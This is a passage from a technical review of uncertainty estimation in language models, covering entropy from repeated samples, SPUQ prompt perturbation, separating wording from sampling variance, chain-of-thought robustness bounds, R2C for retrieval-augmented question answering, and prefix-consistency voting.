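The size of the underestimate depends on the answer format, so it can distort comparisons between kinds of task. If a model guesses evenly between yes and no, its true answer entropy is 0.69 nats, and the average estimate from ten samples is 0.64. If it guesses evenly among ten options, the true entropy is 2.30 nats and the average estimate from ten samples is 1.77. A comparison of average entropies on StrategyQA and MMLU-Pro would therefore set a nearly accurate number against one that is far too low.

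When many different outputs are possible, the entropy estimate can keep rising over dozens of samples. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) sampled formal specifications for 161 programming tasks and grouped the equivalent ones. Mean entropy was 1.00 nats with five samples, 1.97 with thirty and 2.20 with fifty, and it was still rising. This is an extreme case because specifications vary far more than numbers or option letters do, but it shows why an abstention threshold set with five samples will not work for fifty.

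None of this necessarily harms the AUROC, provided the questions stay in the same order. Early samples also help more than later ones. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* treated a hundred samples as the reference and found that the first ten usually gave more information about the distribution of answers than any later ten. In the study by Del and colleagues, going from two samples to five raised the self-consistency AUROC by 5.5 to 6.6 points depending on the domain, and going from five to eight added another 2.0 to 3.3. The AUROC was still rising at eight samples, and ten runs per question were too few to show where it would level off or whether it would eventually catch up with that of stated confidence.

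## Varying the wording, the instruction and the temperature

Repeated sampling shows only the answers that one wording of a question makes likely. If a slightly different wording would lead the model to another answer, ten runs on the original can agree and give no sign of it. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, illustrate this with a StrategyQA question about whether the rapper Jay-Z will reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar. Jay-Z is older, so the answer is yes. GPT-3 answered no with a likelihood of 92%, which means that about nine in ten fresh runs would repeat the mistake. Four rewordings gave a different picture:

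| How the question opens | GPT-3's answer | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| "Will Jay-Z reach" (original) | No | 92% |
| "Is it likely that" | Yes | 83% |
| "Will Jay-Z hit" | No | 97% |
| "Before Kendrick Lamar" | Yes | 94% |
| "Is it possible that" | No | 95% |

GPT-3 looks confident on each wording alone. If each likelihood is treated as the probability of the answer GPT-3 gave, and the remainder as the probability of the other answer, the average entropy for a single wording is 0.26 nats, but the entropy of the answers pooled over all five wordings is 0.67 nats. About 60% of the total uncertainty therefore comes from differences between wordings.

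### How SPUQ scores an answer

SPUQ (sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification) makes $k$ altered versions $(T_i, x_i)$ of a prompt $x_0$ and a temperature $T_0$. The temperature can move by a fixed amount or take a random value. The prompt can change in three ways. ChatGPT can paraphrase it, producing all $k$ versions in one call. The program can also add dummy tokens, such as line breaks, ellipses or extra question marks, or it can remove the system message (the instruction that tells the model it is a helpful assistant) or replace it with a near-equivalent.

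The model answers the original and each altered version once, giving $y_0, \dots, y_k$. The main confidence score measures how well the other answers support $y_0$:

$$c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, s(y_0, y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}.$$

For yes-or-no questions, $s$ is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. For longer answers, it measures textual similarity. The weight $w_i$ is the similarity between the altered prompt and the original, so a poor paraphrase counts for less. In the Jay-Z example, two of the four rewordings give the original answer, and the score is 0.50. Unlike the majority share, this score always refers to the answer to the original prompt, even when most of the rewordings lead to another one. SPUQ can also use the average likelihood or verbalized confidence of the $k+1$ answers instead of their agreement.

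Gao and colleagues tested five older models, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, on four question-answering datasets and one summarization dataset, none of them mathematical. SPUQ cut expected calibration error by about half on average, and by 30% to 70% depending on the model and dataset. On summaries, GPT-3's error fell from 0.393 with plain sampling to 0.214 with SPUQ. Five altered prompts gave most of the benefit, and paraphrasing was the best of the three types of prompt change in more than half of the tests.

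Raising the temperature also helped, so rewording doesn't account for all of the improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the settings on 30 development questions and repeated the choice five times. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, all five choices raised the temperature, by 0.3 or 1.3 from a base of 0.7. The models were also overconfident to begin with, so almost anything that lowered their confidence scores would have reduced the calibration error. But the correlation between confidence and accuracy also improved in most cases, so the scores probably became more informative as well as lower.

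### What a rewording changes

Gao and colleagues associate sampling with aleatoric uncertainty, because language allows many valid outputs for one input. They associate perturbation with epistemic uncertainty, following earlier work that estimated it by disturbing a neural network while it ran, for example by switching off random units. Users of closed commercial models can't do that, so SPUQ disturbs the input instead, on the reasoning that a model which has really learned a fact should produce it under any wording.

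That argument holds only if rewording doesn't change the question's meaning. In the Jay-Z example, "Is it possible that" and "Is it likely that" differ slightly in meaning. The correct answer to all five versions happens to be yes, so the disagreement does expose a fault in the model. On other questions, the paraphraser may change the meaning enough to change the correct answer.

A language model that paraphrases an ambiguous question can settle on one reading, which removes the uncertainty that the rewording should expose. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) compared free paraphrasing by a language model with mechanical rewriting, such as swapping in dictionary synonyms, on ambiguous questions put to a small vision-language model. With free paraphrasing, measured uncertainty fell below that of a baseline with no perturbation, and the AUROC dropped from 0.708 to 0.637.

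Rewording a problem can also remove information. Lai, Zhang and Nissim (2025), in *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, had twelve open models rewrite GSM8K problems and then solve only the rewritten versions. Accuracy fell for every model, by 1.1 to 5.8 percentage points, and manual inspection suggested that some rewritten problems had lost details. When details are missing, disagreement between a model's answers to the original and rewritten problems is little evidence of whether it can solve the original.

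*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) reverses SPUQ's labels. It adds clarifications that resolve a question's ambiguity in different ways, treats disagreement between answers to the clarified versions as aleatoric, and attributes most of the uncertainty remaining within each version to the model. The two schemes are compatible because a clarification is supposed to select one meaning, while a paraphrase is supposed to preserve the original. The correct label therefore depends on how the rewriting affected the question's meaning, which can't be determined from the answers alone.

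*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires prompt variants to share the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring before anyone attributes variance to them. It treats temperature as a separate design choice. SPUQ associates temperature with epistemic uncertainty, which is hard to defend because raising the temperature doesn't change what the model knows.

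Rewording also affects any threshold a system uses to decide when to abstain. Conformal prediction chooses its threshold on a calibration set so that its sets of candidate answers contain the right one at a guaranteed rate. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that rewording only the test questions creates a mismatch with the calibration set, and the guarantee then needs extra conditions. Applying the same rewording to both sets keeps them matched.

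### Separating wording from chance

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, split the total uncertainty into a part within each wording and a part between wordings. If $W$ is one of $m$ equally likely wordings $w_1, \dots, w_m$, then

$$H(A \mid x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} H(A \mid w_j) + I(A; W \mid x).$$

This is the entropy identity for chains, with the wording in place of the chain. The first term on the right is the within-wording part, and the second is the between-wording part, which Cox and colleagues and SPUQ both call epistemic.

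Imagine a problem about a recipe that uses 6 eggs for 4 people, where the solver must find the number of eggs for 6 people. The right answer is 9. A model that adds two eggs for the two extra people gets 8. The experimenter writes three versions and samples two answers to each:

| Wording | Two answers | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A recipe for 4 people uses 6 eggs. How many for 6 people? | 9, 9 | 0 |
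| Six eggs serve 4 people. How many eggs serve 6? | 9, 8 | 0.693 |
| Six eggs serve 4 guests, and 2 more guests arrive. How many eggs now? | 8, 8 | 0 |

The six pooled answers split 3–3, so the total entropy is 0.693. The within-wording part is $(0 + 0.693 + 0)/3 = 0.231$, which leaves 0.462, or two thirds of the total, between wordings. If every wording had given one 9 and one 8, all the disagreement would have been within wordings, but the pooled split would have been the same, so the pooled count can't distinguish the two cases.

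However, taking two samples per wording exaggerates the effect of wording. Suppose the model is equally likely to answer 8 or 9 whatever the wording. The two samples will still agree half the time by chance, and the formula will count some of that agreement as an effect of wording. On average, it will give a total of 0.60 nats and attribute 0.25 of them to wording, although wording's true contribution is zero.

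Variances can be used to correct wording's share for sampling noise. If each 9 counts as 1 and each 8 as 0, the three wordings have means of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the sample variance of those means is 0.25. The sample variances within the wordings are 0, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.167. Each mean comes from two answers, so sampling alone would add half of that average, 0.083, to the variance of the means. Subtracting 0.083 from 0.25 leaves 0.167 for wording, the same as the variance within wordings. The corrected share is one half instead of two thirds, but with only six answers it is still a very rough estimate.

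Cox and colleagues also use variance, but they compute it on numerical representations of the answers, so similar free-text answers count as closer than unrelated ones. They divide the variance between wordings by the total variance to get a prompt sensitivity ratio. They report that sampling across paraphrases identified wrong answers to trivia and search-engine questions better than sampling one prompt, without lowering accuracy.

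Their main comparison sampled six answers, either all from one wording or one from each of six wordings. The second design can't separate the effect of wording from chance, because each wording has only one answer. SPUQ has the same limitation. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that sampling alone produced 10% to 34% of the variance in creative writing tasks, and warns that with one sample per prompt, this variance can be mistaken for an effect of the prompt.

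### Fifteen answers under three perturbations

SPUQ perturbs the question and estimates uncertainty from the answer alone. In *Enhancing Zero-shot Chain of Thought Prompting via Uncertainty-Guided Strategy Selection*, Kumar, Mendke and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to models that write out a chain of thought. They wanted to choose good worked examples for a prompt without knowing any correct answers, so they had to estimate how hard the model found each candidate question.

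They combined three perturbations:

- Sampling at temperature 1, to draw out different chains.
- Changing the trigger phrase, the instruction that starts the reasoning. The five variants included "Let's think step by step." and an empty phrase.
- Rephrasing the question with GPT-4o.

For each question, the model wrote three chains with each of the five trigger phrases: two at temperature 1 with the original wording, and one at temperature 0 with the new wording. The uncertainty estimate is the entropy of the fifteen answers.

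To check the estimate, Kumar and colleagues used the majority share as a confidence score and fitted a straight line predicting accuracy from it. They consider a slope of 1 ideal, meaning that ten more points of confidence go with ten more points of accuracy. They compared the combined method with fifteen samples that varied only through temperature, using two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

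The combined method came closer to a slope of 1 on all four datasets. Temperature alone gave notably low slopes on Logical Fallacy (spotting faulty arguments) and Epistemic Reasoning (inferring what people in a short scenario know or believe), so accuracy rose only slightly as agreement increased. On GSM8K, temperature alone gave a slope above 1.

Kumar and colleagues regard the GSM8K slope as a sign of excessive sensitivity, but a steep slope can help identify errors because accuracy falls quickly as agreement falls. A slope of 1 doesn't guarantee calibration, since a model whose accuracy is always 30 points below its confidence has a slope of 1 and is badly overconfident.

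The experiment also can't show which perturbation was most informative on each dataset, because it didn't test trigger phrases or rephrasing separately. It supports the narrower conclusion that also varying the wording and instruction helped most on Logical Fallacy and Epistemic Reasoning, where temperature alone was weakest. On GSM8K, sampling at a higher temperature already gave a strong signal.

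The measure behaves differently across datasets, as the average entropies show. The table lists them with the accuracy of a single chain at temperature 0. None of the models is a reasoning model in the current sense.

| Dataset | GPT-4o | Phi-3-mini | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.30; 94.8% | 0.45; 85.9% | 1.28; 51.8% |
| StrategyQA (commonsense) | 0.32; 70.7% | 0.39; 67.5% | 0.28; 59.0% |
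| Logical Fallacy | 0.26; 84.8% | 0.37; 87.5% | 0.41; 67.1% |
| Epistemic Reasoning | 0.39; 64.7% | 0.46; 79.8% | 0.42; 65.7% |

On GSM8K, models with lower entropy were more accurate, and the two older OpenAI models also fit this pattern. On Epistemic Reasoning, Phi-3-mini had both the highest entropy and the highest accuracy of the three models. GPT-4o had nearly the same entropy on GSM8K and StrategyQA but made more than five times as many errors on StrategyQA.

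Mistral-7B is the most worrying case. Its average entropy on StrategyQA was only 0.28, so the most common answer to each question must have had an average share of at least 80%. Yet a single chain was right 59% of the time, not far above guessing. On many questions, the model mostly gave the same wrong answer even though the temperature, instruction and wording had all changed.

The average entropy for text-davinci-002 on StrategyQA was 0.83. An even split between yes and no gives only 0.69 nats, so either some outputs were neither yes nor no or the study used a different logarithm base. The first explanation is plausible because the model scored only 16.6% on StrategyQA when the prompt did not ask for reasoning.

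Kumar and colleagues then built prompts from examples in seven bands of uncertainty. GPT-4o did best with high-uncertainty examples on GSM8K and StrategyQA, while text-davinci-002 did best with low-uncertainty ones. On GSM8K, step-by-step prompting without examples gave accuracies of 94.8% for GPT-4o and 51.8% for Mistral-7B. Choosing the band automatically raised these to 95.8% and 57.3%. On StrategyQA, hand-written examples remained best for most models.

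They conclude that the combined estimate is well calibrated and more sensitive than temperature alone. But they used temperature alone to choose among the seven bands, so the accuracy gains are not a clean test of the combined estimate.

### Order, phrasing and language

Lai and colleagues separately varied the order of the worked examples in the prompt, the phrasing of the problem and its language, but only for mathematics. To vary the language, they used MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems translated by humans into ten other languages. Their consistency score is the share of answers that match the most common answer to a problem, averaged over problems.

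The twelve models were most consistent when only the order of the examples changed, with every score above 0.9. They were less consistent across phrasings and least consistent across languages. Much of the inconsistency across languages probably reflects weak language skills rather than uncertainty about the mathematics. The smaller Phi-3 model, for instance, solved 89.2% of the problems in English and 5.2% in Telugu.

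Changing the language can still expose a real error. In one problem, a student has three one-hour classes on each of three days a week and two two-hour classes on each of two days, for 16 weeks. In English, Qwen2.5-72B miscounted the hours on the days with three classes and answered 160. It also got the Bengali version wrong, but it correctly answered 272 in the other nine languages. It is unknown whether repeated English runs would have revealed the mistake.

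Taking the majority answer across variations usually raised accuracy. On MGSM, five solutions with varied phrasing beat eight with reordered examples for ten of the twelve models, which suggests that varying the phrasing produced more useful diversity. Combining all three kinds of variation (19 solutions in total) beat phrasing alone for seven models and did worse for four. Many of these differences are only a few problems out of 250.

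Consistency correlated strongly with accuracy when the phrasing (0.93) or example order (0.87) varied, but not reliably when the language did (0.49). Lai and colleagues suggest that the first two kinds of consistency could therefore be used to measure uncertainty when the correct answers aren't known. But each data point in these correlations is a whole model. The correlations show that more consistent models tend to be more accurate, but they do not show whether one model's consistent answers are more often right than its inconsistent ones.

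### Reasoning steps and tolerance to a changed prompt

A longer chain gives a model more chances to recover from an awkward prompt, but also more chances to go astray. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, a paper published at the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, approach the question mathematically. They represent the prompt as a vector $x$ and the model's state after step $k$ as a vector $h_k$, with

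$$h_1 = f(0, x), \qquad h_k = f(h_{k-1}, x).$$

A perturbation adds $\delta$ to the prompt, and every step then sees the altered prompt. The first assumption, Lipschitz continuity, limits how fast the state can change:

$$\lVert f(h, x) - f(h', x') \rVert \le \gamma \lVert h - h' \rVert + C \lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

The second is that $\gamma < 1$, so each step shrinks whatever difference it inherits from the previous one. Applying the inequality repeatedly bounds the change $\varepsilon_K$ in the state after $K$ steps:

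$$\lVert \varepsilon_K \rVert \le \left( A\gamma^K + \frac{C}{1-\gamma}\,(1-\gamma^K) \right) \lVert \delta \rVert,$$

where $A$ is the largest possible ratio of the change after the first step to the size of the perturbation. If the final answer survives any change in the state smaller than $R$, dividing $R$ by the large bracket gives the size of perturbation that the model is guaranteed to tolerate. With unlimited steps this approaches $R(1-\gamma)/C$.

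Wang and colleagues draw two conclusions: tolerance to a changed prompt grows with the number of steps, and even unlimited steps can't remove the effect of the change. The first doesn't follow from their definitions. The bound shrinks with more steps only if $A$ is greater than $C/(1-\gamma)$. But both the original and the altered chain start from a state of zero, so the Lipschitz inequality makes $A$ at most $C$, which can't exceed $C/(1-\gamma)$. The numbers below take $\gamma = 0.5$, $C = 1$ and $R = 1$:

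| Steps | Guaranteed tolerance if $A = 1$ | Guaranteed tolerance if $A = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The right-hand column shows the growth that Wang and colleagues describe, but the starting condition rules out $A = 4$. In the permitted case, the guarantee weakens with more steps.

The second conclusion is also too strong. The theorem gives an upper limit on the disturbance. A limit above zero means that this argument can't guarantee safety beyond a certain perturbation size, but it doesn't prove that any disturbance remains. The mathematics also leaves out random sampling and treats the state as a smoothly changing vector, although a model that samples a different token can jump to a different line of reasoning.

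The experiments are useful independently of the theorem. Wang and colleagues tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 500 MATH problems, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, using 11 to 29 instruction prompts for each model and benchmark. Each prompt produced one answer per question at temperature 0, so disagreement came from the prompts, not random sampling. They measured disagreement as the entropy of the answers divided by the maximum entropy possible with that number of prompts.

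Disagreement fell as chains got longer, then levelled off within the 16 steps they tried. That pattern pools all the models and questions, so part of it may come from stronger models both writing longer chains and giving steadier answers. A comparison between Llama-3.1-8B and the version of it that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning chains removes some of this difficulty, because the two share an architecture and Wang and colleagues also tested them with the same prompts:

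| Dataset | Accuracy, original → reasoning version | Disagreement, original → reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48.9% → 65.4% | 0.375 → 0.147 |
| MMLU-Pro | 35.1% → 40.2% | 0.347 → 0.303 |
| GPQA | 28.1% → 30.0% | 0.470 → 0.404 |

Reasoning training was associated with a 61% drop in disagreement on MATH, but only 13% on MMLU-Pro and 14% on GPQA. Accuracy also rose most on MATH, so answers there may be more consistent because the model learned to solve more of the problems rather than because of the extra reasoning steps.

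Formatting probably accounts for some of the measured disagreement. In the main experiment, disagreement averaged 0.467 for Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA over 20 prompts, while an even split among the four option letters would give only 0.463. Some outputs must have counted as a fifth answer, so a prompt that changes only how the model writes its answer can look like one that changes the answer itself.

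## Varying searches and reasoning in question answering

Rewording a prompt changes a model's input before it starts to reason. In retrieval-augmented reasoning, the model also receives new input as it reasons, because it searches a collection of documents, reasons about the results and searches again. Such a system can fail because the collection lacks the evidence, because the search query was poor, or because the model drew the wrong conclusion from a good document. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2026; first posted in October 2025) proposes Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning Consistency (R2C), which perturbs both the searches and the reasoning and measures how often the answer stays the same.

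### How R2C disturbs a run

Soudani and colleagues describe a run as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choices. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and the action. Here there are only two actions: search again, or give the final answer. Each state before the last consists of a thought $\tau_t$ and a search query $q_t$, and the last consists of a thought and an answer $r$:

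$$s_t = \langle \tau_t, q_t \rangle \quad (t < N), \qquad s_N = \langle \tau_N, r \rangle.$$

The transition probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ comes from the language model, which reads the documents that the query returned and writes the next thought. A Markov decision process normally includes a reward, but R2C doesn't need one. The formalism mainly supplies notation, although Soudani and colleagues call their method theoretically grounded. The formalism doesn't imply that stable answers are correct, so that claim rests on the experiments.

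R2C first runs the system normally and keeps its answer. It then makes ten more runs, each of which applies one randomly chosen perturbation to the original run:

- Query paraphrasing picks a random search step, keeps the thought and rewords the query, which can bring back different documents.
- Critical rethinking also picks a random search step, but adds a new thought that dismisses the retrieved information as unhelpful or misleading, followed by a fundamentally different query.
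- Answer validation starts from the finished answer. The model summarizes the retrieved documents, checks whether they support the answer and whether the answer fully addresses the question, and then continues from there.

After the perturbation, the system continues as usual until it reaches an answer. In principle, answer validation can accept the original answer at once, but the published prompt always tells the model to produce another search query. The prompt for critical rethinking goes further, giving the model the old query without the documents and telling it to reject whatever the search found.

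With $B$ perturbed runs and answers $r^1, \dots, r^B$, the confidence score is

$$C(x, r) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}[r^b \equiv r],$$

where $\equiv$ means that a language model judges the two answers equivalent. Soudani and colleagues call this majority voting, but the score, like SPUQ's, always refers to the original answer $r$.

### One question, eleven runs

HotpotQA is a set of questions that require combining facts from more than one document. One question asks for the current name of the home ground of the club that the Central District Bulldogs defeated in the 2003 South Australian football final. The correct answer is City Mazda Stadium.

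In the unperturbed run, the model searched for the final and concluded that the Port Adelaide Magpies had defeated the Bulldogs, which reverses the result given in the question. It then searched for Port Adelaide's home ground and answered Thebarton Oval. Two of the perturbed runs went as follows:

| Run | Later searches | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | "home base of Port Adelaide Magpies" | Thebarton Oval |
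| Query paraphrasing, second search | "primary location of Port Adelaide Magpies" | Football Park |
| Answer validation | The 2003 final and the losing team's ground, then Port Adelaide's ground | Adelaide Oval |

The paraphrased query returned three documents that the original query had not found, and the answer changed. In the validation run, the model detected that its documents covered finals from the 1990s but not the 2003 final. It searched again and got the direction of the result right, but still named Port Adelaide as the loser.

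Only one of the ten perturbed runs gave Thebarton Oval, so the confidence score was 0.1. Soudani and colleagues present this low score as a success because the answer was wrong. But nine of the ten runs relied on Port Adelaide, and none reached City Mazda Stadium. The score was low because the runs disagreed about where Port Adelaide plays, and the perturbations did not expose the mistake about which club lost. Six of the ten runs even named the same wrong stadium, three as Football Park and three under its sponsor's name, AAMI Stadium. If Port Adelaide had had a single well-documented ground, the runs could have agreed on it, and a wrong answer would have received a high score.

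In their example of a failure, the question asks who directed the 1987 thriller featuring the actor who played Bob Charles in the comedy series *Not Necessarily the News*. The unperturbed run correctly answered Adrian Lyne, but only four perturbed runs agreed, and the other six answered Curtis Hanson. The unperturbed run had identified the actor as Bryan Murray, while two perturbed runs correctly identified him as Stuart Pankin and reached Lyne through the film *Fatal Attraction*. A confidence of 0.4 therefore describes the original run's faulty reasoning fairly well, but it counts against the method in a test that checks only the final answer.

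### Accuracy of the confidence score

The main experiment used 500 questions from each of three datasets: PopQA, whose questions require a single fact, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require several. The systems searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and read three documents per search. Three of the systems (SelfAsk, ReAct and Search-o1) prompt an ordinary model to search, while ReSearch and Search-R1 use models trained to search. All were built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024.

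The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100, averaged over the five systems. The dataset averages are calculated from the individual results. All resampling methods used ten runs.

| Method | PopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all the documents, regenerate the ending | 64.5 | 71.2 | 76.0 | 70.6 |
| Self-consistency, with every run starting afresh | 78.0 | 71.6 | 73.3 | 74.3 |
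| Cut the original run at a random step and regenerate | 79.1 | 74.2 | 76.3 | 76.5 |
| Ask the model whether its answer is true | 78.0 | 75.7 | 76.2 | 76.7 |
| R2C | 84.6 | 80.9 | 80.5 | 82.0 |

R2C ranked answers best in 14 of the 15 combinations of system and dataset. The exception was SelfAsk on MuSiQue, where keeping the documents fixed scored 81.3 and R2C scored 75.8. Methods based on token probabilities mostly performed poorly, and the simplest entropy measure averaged 48.8, slightly worse than chance.

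Keeping the documents fixed did much more harm on PopQA than on MuSiQue. This is likely because a model answering PopQA's one-fact questions often copies the answer from the page it has just read, so runs that share a page agree whether the page is right or wrong. MuSiQue requires more reasoning after reading, and that reasoning can still vary between runs. However, the fixed-document method also keeps the earlier thoughts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the documents.

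For each confidence score, R2C retrieved an average of 24.7 different documents, compared with 15.4 for self-consistency and 5.8 for the fixed-document method. Its queries were also more varied. Soudani and colleagues attribute the improvement to this diversity, which is plausible but not established, because R2C also has the model criticize its work. Variety alone can't be enough, since random queries would retrieve even more varied documents. Some of the critical rethinking queries in the football example are close to random. One was about Port Adelaide's "cultural impact and historical milestones", although the model needed only the name of a stadium.

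With three perturbed runs, R2C reached an AUROC of about 77, roughly what self-consistency and random cutting achieved with ten. It generated about 700 tokens instead of 1,700, but that count leaves out the computation needed to search for and read the documents. R2C also has to finish the original run before it can start the others, whereas self-consistency can start all its runs at once.

The advantage also appeared with two other models, though its size is uncertain. With Gemma2-9b, R2C had an average AUROC of 80.9, compared with 77.2 for random cutting. With GPT-4o-mini, the averages were 83.5 and 74.2, but most of that gap came from SelfAsk, which got only ten MuSiQue questions (2%) right with that model, so its AUROC there is very imprecise. Without SelfAsk, the gap shrinks from 9.3 points to 2.7.

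### Abstaining and choosing between systems

Soudani and colleagues next had each system decline to answer when its confidence was below 0.9, so R2C accepted an answer only if at least nine of the ten perturbed runs agreed with it. They scored a decision as correct if the system gave a right answer or withheld a wrong one. R2C made the correct decision 80.3% of the time, compared with 75.4% for random cutting and 74.3% for self-consistency.

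These figures need a baseline that the paper doesn't report. The systems answered only 28% of the questions correctly, so one that always declined would make the correct decision 72% of the time. The breakdown by dataset, calculated from the published accuracies, shows where R2C helps:

| Dataset | Always decline | Self-consistency | R2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 62.8% | 71.6% | 78.6% |
| HotpotQA | 66.0% | 68.1% | 74.8% |
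| MuSiQue | 87.2% | 83.1% | 87.4% |

R2C gives a clear improvement on PopQA and HotpotQA. On MuSiQue it does no better than refusing every question, even though its AUROC is 80.5. When so few answers are correct, a score can rank them well above the wrong ones on average and still not identify a group of answers worth accepting.

Soudani and colleagues also used the confidence scores to choose between answers from five systems. For each question, they grouped equivalent answers, added up the R2C scores in each group and chose the group with the highest total. For example, three "Lyon" answers with scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4 outweigh one "Paris" answer with a score of 0.9. This raised average accuracy to 39.9%, compared with 33.0% for the best single system and 37.0% for the best competing selection method. A perfect selector would have reached 47.4%.

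Taking the single most confident answer, without grouping, gave 36.2%. Confidence therefore helped to choose between systems, although Althoubi found almost no benefit from weighting the votes of one model's runs by confidence. Different systems probably offer more useful alternatives than repeated runs of the same one. The rest of the gain came from agreement across systems, but the five systems were not fully independent because they all used the same model family and the same copy of Wikipedia.

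### Which kind of error the perturbations find

Soudani and colleagues tested each perturbation alone, rather than removing it from the full set, for SelfAsk and Search-R1 on PopQA and HotpotQA. For Search-R1, the full set was best on PopQA, but query paraphrasing alone was slightly better on HotpotQA. For SelfAsk, answer validation alone was best and the full set came second.

The experiment shows most clearly that the best perturbation depends on the system. It can't establish that Search-R1's errors come from poor queries and SelfAsk's from faulty inferences, because every perturbation can change the retrieved documents and therefore the reasoning that follows. Answer validation, for example, adds a summary, a critique and a new search. If the answer then changes, the original run may have misread a good document or never found one. AUROC also doesn't measure how many errors had a particular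 cause.

To tell the causes apart, an experimenter would have to change one thing at a time. One test could supply documents known to contain the answer. If a wrong answer then became right, the search was at fault; if it stayed wrong, the inference was the more likely cause. Rewording the query but keeping the same collection would distinguish a poor query from missing evidence. *URAG* (2026), a benchmark for uncertainty in retrieval-based systems, takes a step toward this. It tests retrieval from a collection of irrelevant documents, and treats questions the model can answer unaided separately from those it can't.

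### When every run reads the same document

Suppose a question about the year of an event has the correct answer 1968, and reasonable queries lead to three equally likely pages. Two of them give 1968 and the third gives 1972. The model repeats the year on the page 95% of the time and gives the other year otherwise. If the original run finds the third page and answers 1972, the estimate of its uncertainty depends on whether later runs search again:

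| What varies | Expected agreement with 1972 | Answer entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning only, with the third page fixed | 95% | 0.20 |
| The reasoning and the page | 35% | 0.65 |

With the page held fixed, all ten runs answer 1972 about 60% of the time. This can happen without any reasoning error, because the model is reading its source accurately.

*When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) uses the term "silent error" for cases where every run gives the same wrong answer. When this happens because every run depends on the same defective search result, the paper calls it "retrieval-state lock-in". The search may have returned nothing useful, or a coherent set of facts about the wrong subject. In either case, agreement between runs measures how consistently the model responds to that result.

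A model's own knowledge gives it only limited protection against misleading documents. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) took questions that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 had answered correctly without searching, then added misleading documents. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of misleading documents rose. GPT-4o had known 74 of 100 answers without searching and Llama-3.1 had known 49, but both became similarly overconfident when misleading documents dominated.

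Token probabilities have a related weakness. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) argues that a low probability can reveal an unsupported answer when the retrieved evidence is adequate, but that when the evidence is incomplete, the model may fall back on what it learned in training and give an unsupported answer a high probability.

R2C reduces the risk of lock-in because its perturbed runs search again, but it depends on those searches finding something better. In the football example, rewording the first query returned two of the same three documents, and the model again settled on Port Adelaide. If all three pages in the example about the year had said 1972, varying the page would have left the agreement at 95%. A new query can't correct an error that appears throughout the collection, and every search in these experiments used the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

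## Cutting a chain of thought short and regenerating the rest

One of the methods that Soudani and colleagues compared with R2C cut a run at a random step, had the model regenerate the rest, and checked whether it reached the same answer. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to mathematics and science problems, which the model solves without searching documents. It cuts every run at the same relative point and uses the results to weight votes among the answers to a question.

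### From two endings to a vote

For each question, the procedure repeats three steps $N$ times:

1. The model writes a complete output, and a parser extracts its answer $a_i$.
2. The program keeps the first 75% of the tokens and deletes the rest.
3. The model continues from the cut, sampling as usual, and the parser extracts a second answer.

With $K$ regenerations per run, each run yields a group of $K+1$ answers, and the prefix consistency score of an answer is its share of the group:

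$$c_i(a) = \frac{\text{number of times } a \text{ appears in group } i}{K+1}.$$

The main experiments use $K = 1$, so an answer scores 1 if regeneration reproduces it, and two different answers score ½ each. The vote sums $c_i(a)^n$ over the groups, with $n$ equal to 1, 2 or 3. A higher $n$ gives more weight to reproduced answers. With $n = 3$, a reproduced answer counts eight times as much as one that appeared only once in its group.

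Suppose the correct answer is 12 and five runs go as follows:

| Run | First answer | Answer after regeneration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 12 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 12 | 12 |

A plain vote over the first answers gives 7, by three votes to two. With $n = 3$, the answer 12 gets 2.125 votes, 7 gets 1.25 and 5 gets 0.125. The linear version ($n = 1$) also gives 12 and is equivalent to a plain vote over all ten answers.

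The method doesn't use token probabilities, but the model must be able to continue from the middle of its own chain. Iwase and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out many commercial models, which hide their reasoning or show only a summary.

### How often an answer comes back

The method depends on the probability that the regenerated answer matches the first one. This reproduction rate is $r_C$ when the first answer is correct and $r_W$ when it is wrong.

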